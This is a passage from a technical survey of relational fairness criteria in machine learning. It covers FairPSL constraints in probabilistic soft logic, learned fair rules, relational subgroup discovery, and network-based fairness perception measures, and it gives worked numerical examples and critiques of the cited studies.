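A critic could accept all of these definitions and still deny that they amount to a new kind of fairness. F1 has one free variable, so it is true or false of each employee and is therefore a property of the employee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relations from properties with the example of marriage, which is a relation between two people, while being married to Cleopatra is a property of Antony alone. Likewise, Manager(u, v) is a relation, but having no manager of one's own gender is a property. If company A records that property in a column of its personnel file, the company's failure is an ordinary failure of demographic parity between the people marked "yes" and the people marked "no".

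Computer scientists routinely make this translation, which they call propositionalization. *Propositionalization-based relational subgroup discovery with RSD* (Železný and Lavrač, 2006) uses the example of describing what eastbound trains have in common. The program turns facts about individual cars into yes-or-no features of the whole train, such as "has a short rectangular car without double sides". One rule built from such features covers all ten eastbound trains and only one westbound train. The method requires that it be clear what the individuals are, and Železný and Lavrač note that it cannot learn family relationships, for example. A promotion decision is about one employee, so the translation works here.

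But the column depends on other people's data, so one departure can change it for a whole team. Suppose a woman who manages 20 women in company A leaves and a man replaces her. If 10 of the 20 had been promoted, the protected group grows to 90 people with 17 promotions, and the unprotected group shrinks to 110 with 43. RD falls from 0.31 to 0.20 and RC rises from 0.25 to 0.48, although the company has not changed any decisions. An auditor therefore needs to know who managed whom on the day of each decision.

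The 20 women underwent what Peter Geach called a "mere Cambridge" change, meaning that a new description applied to them although the event itself changed only someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* gives the example of Xanthippe, who became a widow when Socrates died. This example also supports the critic, because widowhood is a marital status, and Farnadi and colleagues list marital status among the ordinary sensitive attributes. Dependence on another person is therefore not unique to relational criteria, although a death usually changes one person's marital status, while a single appointment moved 20 people between groups.

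Employees who share a manager also provide less evidence than the same number of independent employees. Suppose the 70 protected employees work in seven teams of ten, and the outcomes of any two teammates have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction divides 70 by 1 + 9 × 0.2, so the group provides only as much information as 25 independent employees. Recording the relationship in a column does not remove this problem. *Fair and Actionable Causal Prescription Ruleset* (2025), which analyses a single table, acknowledges that one of its assumptions fails if the rows depend on one another.

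Sometimes the auditor also has to infer who belongs to the protected group. A manager's gender may be missing from the records, and a wrong guess then puts the whole team in the wrong group. Loveland and Koutra study neighbourhoods that depend on the classes of a person and the person's neighbours, which the model is supposed to predict. Farnadi and colleagues' counts can handle uncertainty by using truth values between 0 and 1. An employee for whom F1 has the value 0.7 adds 0.7 to n1 and 0.3 to n2. They also prove that FairPSL, their method for enforcing the criterion, stays efficient, but the proof covers only groups whose membership is known in advance and is either 0 or 1.

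Any one pattern of relationships can be recorded as a column in a personnel file, but no ordinary file has a column for every pattern. Suppose a company records five yes-or-no facts about each person and three kinds of tie between people. Conditions such as "some colleague who reviews this person is a woman" or "every colleague who reviews this person is a woman" give 30 ways to divide the staff. Following ties for two steps gives 180 more, and three steps another 1,080, even without combining conditions. Wrobel, in *An Algorithm for Multi-relational Discovery of Subgroups*, notes that the linked tables of a database can in theory always be merged into one, but the result can be unmanageably large.

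Relational criteria need different data and more careful statistics, as these replies show, but the critic is right that they don't involve a different idea of fairness. For a given database, a pattern can be translated exactly into a column, so everything known about group criteria also applies to relational criteria, including their weaknesses. For example, a perfect classifier can fail the test, and a company can pass it while shifting its refusals onto one part of the protected group.

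### Finding the patterns

Someone has to choose the pattern that defines the protected group, because Farnadi and colleagues assume in their 2018 and 2019 papers that it is given and leave its discovery to future work. They also note that many patterns are possible. For example, male bosses might hold women back, but female bosses might also favour women.

Analysts who rely on their own hypotheses can miss segregation by looking at the wrong level of detail. Baroni and Ruggieri, in *Segregation discovery in a social network of companies*, give the example of a university with two departments. Their segregation index is 0 if a minority and the majority are spread across the departments in the same way, and 1 if they are completely separate. The index is 0.49 among faculty and 0.01 among administrative staff, but 0.81 for everyone together. Baroni and Ruggieri therefore wrote a program that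 searches for segregated groups, and applied it to the directors of 2.15 million Italian companies. The network determines which companies belong together, but attributes such as sex and age still define the groups of directors.

A search also needs a way to rank the gaps it finds. *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (Choi, Farnadi and colleagues, 2019) looks for cases in which revealing sensitive attributes changes a person's probability of a favourable decision by more than a set amount. Such a case is called a "discrimination pattern", which is different from a discriminative pattern. In data on criminal defendants, the largest change was 0.42, but it applied to only 0.02% of people. When the ranking also took account of group size, the top pattern was a change of 0.19 that applied to 3.33%. On one credit dataset, the search had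 to examine just one in several million possible patterns, but it covered only people's attributes, not their relationships.

Searches that do use relationships are older. Wrobel described one in 1997, using the example of patients who had once been treated in a small hospital. The program scores a group by multiplying its share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate. In company A, employees with a same-gender manager make up 65% of the staff, and their promotion rate is 40.8%, compared with 30% overall. They score 0.65 × 0.108 = 0.07, while women score 0. Since a promotion rate cannot exceed 100%, no group of fewer than 20 employees can score more than 0.07, so a search for the single best group can skip all groups that small.

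Wrobel's program cannot describe people who have no manager of their own gender, because its descriptions can state only that linked records exist. It could still find people who have at least one such manager, as in this calculation, if the analyst allowed it to match employees and managers by gender. Železný and Lavrač's program allows negative conditions, so it could describe the protected group directly. They tested it on problems such as chess endgames, telephone calls and traffic accidents, but not on fairness.

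It is now practical to search very large networks for rules about chains of ties, such as "computer scientists who follow an artist tend to be men". In *Mining Path Association Rules in Large Property Graphs (with Appendix)*, Sasaki and Karras (2024) ran an approximate search of this kind in under 11 minutes on Pokec, a social network with about 1.6 million users in their data. Their check for gender bias is less convincing. They conclude that men are more likely than women to have friends who list their education. But dividing their totals by the numbers of men and women, as their own definition requires, gives 0.37 for men and 0.56 for women, the opposite of their conclusion. The check also measures what users' friends list in their profiles, not a decision about anyone.

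*On Structural Explanation of Bias in Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Wang and Wang, 2022) starts from a single person and identifies the ties that contribute most to a model's bias in its prediction for that person. These ties could suggest a pattern, but an analyst would still have to turn them into a general rule.

More recent searches mostly use single tables again. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) looks for subpopulations, defined by combinations of attribute values, that explain a gap between two groups. *Fair and Actionable Causal Prescription Ruleset* takes the protected group as given. An analyst could add relational columns to the table before using either method, but would first have to choose among the many possible columns. None of these works searches a network for relational groups that a decision disadvantages, although the earlier programs contain most of the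 necessary parts.

An auditor who runs such a search should check any pattern it finds on decisions the search did not use, since testing many groups produces false alarms. Dividing the company by manager, so that each team falls entirely within one half, is safer than dividing employees at random. In a random split, teammates in different halves would share a manager, whose habits could make the same false pattern appear in both.

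## Making predictions satisfy a relational criterion

An audit can show that a model disadvantages a relational group, but it doesn't correct the model's predictions. FairPSL, the method of Farnadi and colleagues, adds the δ-fairness window to the calculation that produces the predictions, so the model can output only values that pass the test. It extends probabilistic soft logic (PSL), a language for predicting many connected facts at once, which Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015) described in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*.

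### Weighted rules and soft truth values

A PSL model is a list of if-then rules, each with a weight that expresses how much it matters. One rule in the promotion example is

PositiveOpinion(e1, e2) ∧ Manager(m, e1) → PositiveOpinion(m, e2)

If e1 thinks well of e2, then e1's manager m probably does too. PSL applies the rule to every combination of employees. Each ground atom, such as PositiveOpinion(Hal, Jo), has a truth value anywhere between 0 and 1, and three formulas replace the usual "and", "or" and "not":

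- x ∧ y = max(x + y − 1, 0)
- x ∨ y = min(x + y, 1)
- ¬x = 1 − x

A rule holds completely if its conclusion is at least as true as its condition. Otherwise, its distance to satisfaction is the shortfall:

distance = max(0, condition − conclusion)

In the five-person company of the previous section, Gina manages Hal, and Hal manages Jo. Suppose Hal's opinion of Jo is 0.8. Manager(Gina, Hal) is 1, so the condition is max(0.8 + 1 − 1, 0) = 0.8. If Gina's opinion of Jo is 0.3, the distance is 0.5. A companion rule passes negative opinions upwards in the same way. Its condition is 0.2 and its conclusion is 0.7, so its distance is 0. If Gina's opinion is x, the two distances add up to |x − 0.8|, so together the rules pull Gina's opinion towards Hal's.

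PSL gives every complete assignment of truth values a probability density proportional to

exp(−Σ weight × distance^p)

where the sum covers all applications of all rules and p is 1 or 2. The most probable values are therefore those with the smallest weighted sum of distances. The solver leaves known values alone and chooses the others. It may never break a rule with infinite weight, and two such rules in the promotion model force ToPromote(v) to equal IsQualified(v).

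The choice of p matters when opinions conflict. Suppose Iris, whom Gina also manages, rates Jo at 0.2. With p = 1, every value of Gina's opinion from 0.2 to 0.8 is equally good. With p = 2, the only solution is 0.5.

If every atom had to be exactly true or false, finding the most probable values would be NP-hard, and no known method would be fast on every large problem. Allowing intermediate values makes the problem convex, as Bach and colleagues show. Any local minimum of a convex problem is also a global minimum, so a solver can't get stuck at a worse solution, and PSL can solve large problems of this kind quickly.

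### Adding the fairness window

With a refusals among n1 protected people and c among n2 unprotected people, the window for risk difference is −δ ≤ a/n1 − c/n2 ≤ δ. Multiplying by n1n2 turns it into two constraints:

- n2·a − n1·c ≤ δ·n1·n2
- n2·a − n1·c ≥ −δ·n1·n2

Company A refused 63 of 70 protected employees and 77 of 130 unprotected ones, so n2·a − n1·c = 130 × 63 − 70 × 77 = 2,800. With δ = 0.001, the constraints allow only values between −9.1 and 9.1. The ratio measures yield constraints in the same way. For example, a risk ratio of at most 1 + δ becomes n2·a ≤ (1 + δ)·n1·c.

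Farnadi and colleagues prove that the problem stays convex if F1 and F2, the formulas that define the groups, contain only observed atoms whose values are exactly 0 or 1. The proof is short:

1. Membership is known, so n1 and n2 are fixed numbers and each person belongs entirely to one group.
2. A refusal has the value 1 − d(v), where d(v) is the decision. So a equals n1 minus the sum of d(v) over the protected group, and c equals n2 minus the sum over the unprotected group.
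3. Substituting these sums makes both constraints linear in the decisions.
4. If two sets of predictions satisfy a linear constraint, so does any weighted average of them. The permitted predictions therefore form a convex set.
5. Each distance to satisfaction is the larger of 0 and a linear function, which is convex, and so is a weighted sum of such distances or of their squares. The solver is still minimizing a convex function over a convex set.

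The constraint applies to truth values, not to final decisions. Suppose ten protected employees each have a truth value of 0.4, while four of ten unprotected employees have a value of 1 and six have a value of 0. Both groups average 0.4, so the risk difference is 0. But if the company promotes everyone above 0.5, it promotes four unprotected employees and no protected ones. Promoting each person at random, with a probability equal to their truth value, would preserve parity on average, but few employers would do that.

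### When the model has to guess who is in the group

If the model must predict a manager's gender, it must also predict who is in the protected group. Then n1 and n2 are unknown, and the constraints contain products of unknowns, such as n2·a. PSL cannot express these products because its arithmetic rules allow only linear combinations, as *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) notes. Another problem is that the solver could close the gap by changing its predictions of who is in the group, without promoting anyone.

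Even when group membership is known, the problem can stop being convex if membership is fractional. Suppose two employees each belong to the protected group to degree 0.7 and to the unprotected group to degree 0.3, so n1 = 1.4 and n2 = 0.6. Promoting only one of them gives a = 0.7 and c = 0.3, so both refusal rates are 50%, whichever employee is promoted. Averaging these two fair solutions gives each employee a score of 0.5. The "and" formula then yields a = 0.4 and c = 0, so the refusal rates become 29% and 0%. The average of two permitted solutions can therefore be forbidden, which cannot happen in a convex problem.

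An analyst can avoid both difficulties by guessing each person's group and treating the guesses as facts. The solver works again, but it guarantees parity only between the guessed groups.

### Two tests on simulated data

In 2018, Farnadi and colleagues tested FairPSL on three synthetic datasets of about 100 conference papers each, with 20 institutes, 30 reviewers and two reviews per paper. The protected group was student authors not affiliated with a top-ranked institute. The model used the area chair's summaries of the reviews to infer which papers were good enough for their authors to present.

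Zhang and Ramesh (2020) rebuilt the simulation for *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures*. They explain that two probabilities control the bias, the probability that a reviewer praises a good paper by a protected student and the probability that a reviewer praises a good paper by an unprotected student. The table gives both probabilities, along with the AUC before and after adding the risk-difference constraint with δ = 0.001. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

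| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of praise, protected / unprotected | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.9 |
| AUC, protected students | 0.935 → 0.924 | 0.575 → 0.541 | 0.926 → 0.931 |
| AUC, unprotected students | 0.722 → 0.726 | 0.944 → 0.838 | 0.727 → 0.737 |
| AUC, non-students | 0.882 → 0.887 | 0.877 → 0.829 | 0.701 → 0.769 |
| AUC, all authors | 0.834 → 0.887 | 0.810 → 0.776 | 0.762 → 0.793 |

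The constraint necessarily pushed the fairness measures to their ideal values. On dataset 2, FairPSL made the predictions worse for every group, and by 0.106 for unprotected students, although Farnadi and colleagues conclude that it does not hurt accuracy. The largest overall gain, on dataset 1, is doubtful because the figure of 0.887 for all authors is identical to the one for non-students and may be a misprint.

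Dataset 2 is the only one in which reviewers treated good papers the same whichever group of students wrote them. The constraint therefore had little bias to correct there, and much of the gap it removed may have been due to chance. This may be why accuracy fell, but three small datasets aren't enough to establish it.

The 2019 test used seven synthetic organizations of 100 employees, with five direct subordinates per manager. Farnadi and colleagues assigned employees to group A or B at random and made 40% of them qualified for promotion. In the first three organizations, reviewers underrated qualified members of the other group, giving them a positive opinion 0%, 33% or 66% of the time. The fourth had no bias. In the last three, reviewers overrated unqualified members of their own group, giving them a positive opinion 33%, 66% or 100% of the time. The researchers gave the model the hierarchy,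 the group labels and the submitted reviews, which covered 60% of opinions, but not anyone's qualifications or performance.

With δ = 0.001, AUC stayed close to that of ordinary PSL in all seven organizations. It often rose for the protected group, and overall AUC rose slightly in the sixth and seventh organizations, where favouritism was strongest. The results appear only as a bar chart, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. Farnadi and colleagues report similar results in organizations of 50 to 500 employees. They also found more discrimination when one group worked only at the bottom of the hierarchy, but the constraint was as effective there as elsewhere.

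### Why a constraint can raise accuracy

A constraint limits the solutions available to the solver, so it can worsen the fit to the observed opinions but not improve it. But if those opinions are biased, the constrained predictions can be closer to the truth.

Take ten protected and ten unprotected employees, with four qualified people in each group, and suppose biased reviews produce these scores:

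| | Before | After equalizing averages |
|---|---|---|
| Protected, qualified | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Protected, unqualified | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Unprotected, qualified | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Unprotected, unqualified | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Before the change, the six unqualified employees in the unprotected group outrank the four qualified employees in the protected group. That makes 24 of the 96 pairs of a qualified and an unqualified employee wrong, for an AUC of 0.75. The groups average 0.26 and 0.72. If the solver minimizes squared changes, the cheapest way to equalize the averages is to raise every protected score by 0.23 and lower every unprotected score by 0.23. Every qualified employee then outranks every unqualified one, and AUC is 1. (A uniform shift cannot change rankings within a group, so the gains within the protected group in 2019 must have come from the way the rules spread opinions through the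 hierarchy.)

This works because the same share of each group is qualified in both of Farnadi and colleagues' simulations, so the constraint pushes predictions towards a parity that exists. If 20% of the protected group and 60% of the unprotected group were qualified, the constraint could make accurate scores less accurate.

Theoretical results support the same idea with equal opportunity in place of parity. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that, in a simplified setting, learning under an equal opportunity constraint can recover the classifier that is most accurate for the true population, even when the training data misrepresent one group, for example through biased labels. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends this result to any data distribution, but only if the most accurate classifier is fair and robust and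 the bias meets certain conditions. An employer who doesn't know how biased its reviews are cannot easily check whether these conditions hold.

The newer *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) describes the assumed bias as a logical rule instead of imposing equality. For example, a rule can specify that lenders wrongly refuse 10% of the people in poor neighbourhoods who could repay. The method then trains a classifier whose predictions match the biased data once the assumed bias is applied to them. In simulations where the groups truly differed, this preserved the difference, while methods that impose parity removed it. The analyst must know how strong the bias is, or estimate it from a sample with both biased and correct labels. The experiments use individual attributes and images, but the rule language can also express rules about ties.

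An experiment by Adriaensen and colleagues also suggests that the labels used to score such methods can affect how they compare. The data covered 856 students and included both their real exam results and guesses about who would pass, made by people whom researchers had primed to be biased against male students. ProbLog4Fairness predicted the real results better than the competing fairness methods. When the same models were scored against the biased guesses, the competitors looked better.

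### Learning the rules as well

In FairPSL, a person writes the rules, and the constraint only adjusts the predictions they produce. Zhang and Ramesh argue that this leaves any bias in the rules uncorrected. Their program, Fair-A3SL, uses reinforcement learning to build rules one predicate at a time. When a set of rules is complete, the program learns the rules' weights, makes predictions under the δ-fairness constraints, and rewards the set according to how well it fits the data. It can also penalize violations of equalized odds. That criterion cannot be a constraint on predictions because it depends on the true outcomes, which are known only for the training data.

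They tested it on simulated peer reviews with the same bias as the third 2018 dataset and δ = 0.1:

| | AUC | Risk difference | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules, no constraint | 0.835 | 0.277 | 0.523 |
| Hand-written rules, constraint (FairPSL) | 0.789 | 0.0005 | 0.135 |
| Learned rules, no constraint | 0.854 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Learned rules, constraint | 0.804 | 0.0002 | 0.197 |
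| Same, with mild equalized odds penalty | 0.812 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Same, with strong equalized odds penalty | 0.740 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Learning the rules did more to preserve accuracy than the constraint did, and it removed three-quarters of the risk difference without any constraint. The mild penalty almost closed the gap in true positive rates without visibly lowering AUC, while the strong penalty lowered AUC by 0.07. Most of these AUC figures have standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05 across test runs, so only the larger differences are informative.

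FairPSL's AUC fell by 0.046 here, but rose by 0.031 on the 2018 dataset with the same bias. This difference could be due to chance or to the different prediction targets. Farnadi and colleagues compared predictions with the papers' true quality, whereas Zhang and Ramesh predicted whether the area chair's summary was positive, which depends on the biased reviews. A model that corrects for bias will look less accurate when measured against a biased target, as it did with the students' exams.

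One of the learned rules is also hard to call fair. Under this rule, if a paper's author is a student and a reviewer praised the paper, the summary tends to be negative. The constraints do not rule this out because they compare students only with other students.

The other two tests used real data but grouped people by attributes. On records of criminal defendants, Fair-A3SL had an AUC of 0.710 and a risk difference between racial groups of 0.004. The most accurate competing method had an AUC of 0.713 and a risk difference of 0.052. On movie ratings, Fair-A3SL had the lowest error and the smallest gap between the average ratings predicted for women and men.

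### Penalties instead of limits

A constraint gives parity absolute priority, however much it distorts the other predictions. Dickens, Singh and Getoor (2020), in *HYPERFAIR*, make unfairness one more weighted term in the sum that PSL minimizes. For two groups with average predictions A and B, the term is

weight × |A − B| = weight × (max(0, A − B) + max(0, B − A))

Both parts are distances of the kind PSL already uses, so the problem stays convex. The modeller can trade fairness against accuracy by changing the weight, but loses the guarantee that the gap will be below δ.

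The test used about 450,000 ratings of 1,000 movies by 3,000 people, with women as the protected group. With the penalty weighted at 1, the gap between women's and men's average predicted ratings fell from 0.0270 to 0.0215, while the typical error rose from 0.931 to 0.945. A standard recommender with a similar penalty had the same error and a gap of only 0.0106. When Dickens and colleagues used the method to correct another recommender's predictions, larger weights brought the gap close to zero with only a modest rise in error. A second penalty, meant to equalize errors in predicting women's and men's ratings, did not improve on PSL without it.

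They also retested the rules from *A Fairness-aware Hybrid Recommender System* (2018), an earlier attempt to make PSL recommendations fairer, and found that the rules improved neither measure. In Zhang and Ramesh's comparison, those rules reduced error but not the gap in average ratings.

### Real relational data

No published test appears to apply FairPSL, Fair-A3SL or HyperFair to real decisions in which ties define the protected group. The existing tests use such groups only with simulated data, and define groups by gender or race when the data are real. Movie recommenders use relations, such as similarity between users, only to make predictions.

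In *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*, Greco, Alberici and colleagues (2023) apply fairness constraints written as logical statements to a different system, which combines logic with neural networks. In *Fair-RGNN*, Chuang, Lai and colleagues try to remove bias that spreads through several ties in a knowledge graph, a large network of facts about people and things. In *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, Sasaki (2025) compares fairness methods on networks drawn from YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, which are much larger than earlier test networks. Although these data are real and relational, the benchmark still measures bias by sensitive attributes.

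A convincing test of FairPSL would need a company's promotion records, its reporting lines at the time of each decision, and a measure of merit that does not come from the managers suspected of bias. Many companies have the records and reporting lines, but an independent measure of merit is much harder to find. Without one, nobody can tell whether the constraint has corrected a bias or introduced an error.

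## Judging fairness by comparison with one's neighbours

The last two sections used ties to define protected groups and then compared promotion rates across a whole company. Employees rarely see those rates, but they do see which of their coworkers got promoted. Masrour and colleagues base a measure of fairness on this narrower view. They draw on equity theory, a psychological theory that people's satisfaction depends on comparing what they receive with what they think they should.

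### Fairness perception and visibility

Let h(v) be 1 if the decision-maker accepts person v and 0 if not, and let y(v) be v's true outcome, such as whether v is qualified. The expectation E(v) is the acceptance rate among those of v's neighbours who have the same true outcome as v. A qualified applicant looks only at qualified neighbours, and an unqualified applicant only at unqualified ones. This gives two measures:

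- fairness perception: f(v) = 1 if h(v) ≥ E(v), and f(v) = 0 otherwise
- fairness visibility of a group: the share of its members with f(v) = 1

Two groups have visibility parity if their visibility is equal. For brevity, we call a person with f(v) = 1 "content", although the label is not based on asking people how they feel.

With yes-or-no decisions, an accepted person is always content, because E(v) cannot exceed 1. A rejected person is content only if E(v) is 0, which means that no comparable neighbour was accepted. (The formula is undefined for someone with no comparable neighbours, but 0 is the natural value.) A group's visibility is therefore its acceptance rate plus the share of its members who were rejected and have no comparable neighbour who was accepted.

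Masrour and colleagues propose four axioms for any measure of this kind:

- Locality: a person's perception depends only on the decisions about that person and the neighbours.
- Monotonicity: a better decision for a person never lowers that person's perception, if the neighbours' decisions stay the same.
- Neighbourhood expectation: more acceptances among the neighbours never raise a person's perception, if the person's own decision stays the same.
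- Homogeneity: two people have the same perception if their neighbourhoods match exactly in ties, attributes, true outcomes and decisions.

These four axioms permit very different measures. A measure that always equals 1 satisfies them all, as does one in which rejected people stay content until more than half of their neighbours are accepted. Since homogeneity covers only people with the same attributes, the axioms would even allow a measure in which women expect less than men.

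A further drawback is that the measure reaches its best value if the decision-maker rejects everyone. Every expectation is then 0 and everyone is content, as Masrour and colleagues point out. Accepting everyone has the same effect. If people compare themselves with all their neighbours, whatever their true outcomes, any other set of decisions in a connected network leaves someone discontented, because at least one rejected person must have an accepted neighbour.

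### Eight applicants at exact parity

Eight equally qualified applicants belong to two groups, A and B. A bank accepts the four with an asterisk.

```
A3 --- A1* --- A2* --- A4
        |
       B1* --- B2* --- B3 --- B4
```

The bank accepts half of each group, so demographic parity is exact. The four accepted applicants are content. The others compare themselves with the plain average of their neighbours:

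| Rejected applicant | Neighbours | Neighbours' acceptance rate | Fairness perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | A1 | 1 | 0 |
| A4 | A2 | 1 | 0 |
| B3 | B2, B4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B4 | B3 | 0 | 1 |

Visibility is 0.50 for A and 0.75 for B. The whole gap is due to B4, whose only acquaintance was also rejected. If B4 knew B2 instead of B3, both groups would have a visibility of 0.50, even though the bank would have made the same decisions.

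If the bank instead accepts all four members of A and nobody in B, visibility rises to 1.00 for A but stays at 0.75 for B, because B1 is the only member of B who knows anyone in A. The gap is 0.25, the same as under exact parity. Without the tie between A1 and B1, all eight applicants would be content, and the bank would satisfy visibility parity despite rejecting everyone in B. Visibility parity can therefore fail to detect discrimination when groups are segregated.

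### Papers at a machine-learning conference

Masrour and colleagues tried the measure on the 2,212 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) reviewed for its 2020 meeting. The nodes are papers, and two papers have a tie if they share an author or if their authors had worked together before. There are 36,097 ties, or about 33 per paper. Masrour and colleagues give an average of 16 because they count each tie for only one of its two papers. They treated a paper as acceptable if the reviewers' average rating was above 5, and as famous if at least one author was in the top 500 by h-index on a Google Scholar list for machine learning.

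| | Famous authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 272 | 1,940 |
| Accepted | 107 (39%) | 580 (30%) |
| Acceptable papers accepted | 94 of 106 (88.7%) | 495 of 600 (82.5%) |
| Unacceptable papers accepted | 13 of 166 (7.8%) | 85 of 1,340 (6.3%) |

Masrour and colleagues conclude that the decisions favoured famous authors. The difference between 39% and 30% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because famous authors' papers also had better ratings. If the conference had treated these papers like others of the same acceptability, it would have accepted about 98 of them, nine fewer than it did, and that difference could plausibly be chance. The evidence of favouritism is stronger for papers with an author from one of ten top universities. The conference accepted 90% of the acceptable papers in that group and 81% of the other acceptable papers. For unacceptable papers, the rates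 were 9.4% and 5.6%.

Fairness perception showed the opposite pattern. When papers were compared only with their direct neighbours, most of the famous authors' papers had a fairness perception of 0, and most of the other papers had a value of 1.

Degree explains the reversal. Famous authors' papers have more ties, so the average across their neighbours is less likely to be exactly zero, which is the only case in which a rejected paper counts as content. Across the conference, 6.5% of unacceptable papers were accepted. If acceptances were independent, the chance that none of a rejected paper's unacceptable neighbours was accepted would be 71% with five such neighbours (0.935⁵) and 13% with 30. Masrour and colleagues suggest that having more ties raises a paper's expected value, but an average does not rise just because it covers more neighbours.

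The data fit this account. The expected value was close to zero for about 10% of famous authors' rejected papers and more than 40% of other authors' rejected papers. Counting these papers together with the accepted ones gives a visibility of roughly 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.10 = 0.45 for famous authors and at least 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58 for everyone else. At one step, visibility therefore partly measures how many ties a group has.

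### Why larger neighbourhoods recover acceptance rates

Masrour and colleagues' remedy is to widen the neighbourhood from direct ties to everyone within δ steps. They prove that visibility then converges to the group's acceptance rate if the network is connected and the decision-maker accepts at least one qualified and one unqualified person. The proof takes four steps:

1. In a connected network, some number of steps is enough to get from anyone to anyone else. Once δ reaches that number, everyone's neighbourhood is the whole population.
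2. The expectation of a qualified person is then the acceptance rate among all qualified people, which is the true positive rate. For an unqualified person it is the false positive rate. By assumption, both are above 0.
3. An accepted person is content, since 1 is at least as large as any rate. A rejected person is not, since 0 is less than either rate. So f(v) = h(v) for everyone.
4. The average of f over a group is therefore the average of h, which is the group's acceptance rate.

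Visibility parity at every sufficiently large δ is thus equivalent to demographic parity. Among the eight applicants, two steps are enough. B4 can then see that B2 got a loan, and both groups have a visibility of 0.50. In the ICLR data, visibility fell for both groups as δ grew, but faster for the less famous authors, until famous authors came out ahead. (That network is not connected, so the figures did not settle exactly at 0.39 and 0.30.)

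The assumption in step 2 excludes perfect classifiers. A perfect classifier accepts no unqualified people, so it rejects all of a rejected person's comparable neighbours too. Everyone is therefore content at every δ, and visibility parity holds even if the groups have different acceptance rates. In the first section's bank example, 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men would repay. If the bank approved exactly those people, visibility would be 100% for both groups. If it also approved one man who would default, and everyone could see everyone else, visibility would drop to 40% for women and 61% for men, a gap of 21 points.

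Widening the neighbourhood also removes the reason for using a network, because after many steps the result is just the acceptance rate, which an auditor can calculate without knowing any ties. With a one-step neighbourhood, the result depends heavily on degree. An intermediate δ might combine useful features of these two extremes, but neither the theorem nor the ICLR study provides a way to choose it.

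### Homophily and decisions that satisfy parity

Charpentier uses a similar function to argue that homophily can make fair decisions look unfair. This version ignores true outcomes, compares each person with all neighbours, and lets h be any score from 0 to 1, such as a probability of acceptance. Ties are random. Two people have one with probability p_in if they belong to the same group and p_out if they do not, and homophily is

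ρ = (p_in − p_out) / (p_in + p_out)

The main theorem concerns rules that satisfy demographic parity. It gives the expected gap in visibility between groups A and B as c·ρ·Γ plus smaller terms, where c is a positive constant and

Γ = (mean score in A − mean score in B) − (mean score of A's neighbours − mean score of B's neighbours)

Under exact parity, however, Γ is zero. If both groups have a mean score of 0.4, any mixture of neighbours from the two groups also has an expected mean of 0.4, no matter how segregated the network is. Charpentier acknowledges this in a remark after the proof and attributes any remaining gap to differences in degree or in the distribution of scores. The theorem therefore does not establish its main claim, that the gap grows in proportion to homophily even under parity.

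Homophily can still create a gap in visibility by giving the groups different numbers of ties. Suppose 80 of 100 people belong to a majority, p_in is 0.06, p_out is 0.02, and a bank accepts a random 30% of each group. Majority members average about five ties, and minority members fewer than three. About 21% of rejected majority members know nobody who got a loan, compared with 44% of rejected minority members. Visibility is about 0.45 for the majority and 0.61 for the minority, so the minority appears more content, as the less famous authors did at ICLR. If the two groups were the same size, the expected gap would be zero at any level of homophily.

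Charpentier also reports a simulation of 400 people in which the perceived gap rises almost linearly with homophily while the true gap stays close to zero. The published settings are inconsistent with a true gap near zero. Each score is 0.7 times a group component, plus 0.3 times a component that increases with degree, plus a little noise. The group component averages 2/3 in group A and 1/3 in group B, which builds in a mean gap of 0.7 × 1/3 ≈ 0.23.

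With these settings, the perceived gap should also shrink as homophily rises. Without homophily, everyone's neighbours average about halfway between the groups. Counting only the group component, 81% of A and 19% of B score above that point. With complete segregation, people compare themselves only with their own group, and 54% of A and 46% of B score above their group's average. An intermediate line of Charpentier's proof also implies this, because it makes the gap proportional to the difference in mean scores times a factor that falls as ρ rises. The simulation behind the published graph probably used other settings.

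### The friendship paradox

Another possible source of perceived unfairness is the friendship paradox, which means that people's friends have, on average, at least as many friends as they do. In the six-person network of the first section, people have 2 ties on average, but the mean number of ties among a person's neighbours averages 2.5, because popular people appear in many neighbourhoods. If popular people are also more likely to be accepted, others may see a higher acceptance rate among their neighbours than there is in the population. *Generalized Friendship Paradoxes in Network Science* (2025) proves a version of the paradox for eigenvector centrality, which gives a person more weight for having well-connected neighbours. It also links such effects to the dissatisfaction people feel when they compare themselves with others online.

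Charpentier states the effect as an identity, in which the plain mean of everyone's neighbour averages equals the degree-weighted mean of the decisions. The proof supports this only if the neighbour averages are also weighted by degree. The plain and weighted means of the neighbour averages differ, for example, in a star-shaped network where one central person knows four others, who know only that person, and a bank accepts only the central person.

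| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Degree-weighted mean of the decisions | (4 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 8 = 0.5 |
| Degree-weighted mean of neighbour averages | (4 × 0 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 0.5 |
| Plain mean of neighbour averages | (0 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 0.8 |

The plain mean, which counts each person once, is the relevant one for visibility. *Node-based Generalized Friendship Paradox fails* (Evtushenko and Kleinberg, 2021) gives the correct formula, which weights each person's outcome by the sum of 1/degree over that person's neighbours. In the star, the centre's weight is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the mean is 4 × 1 / 5 = 0.8.

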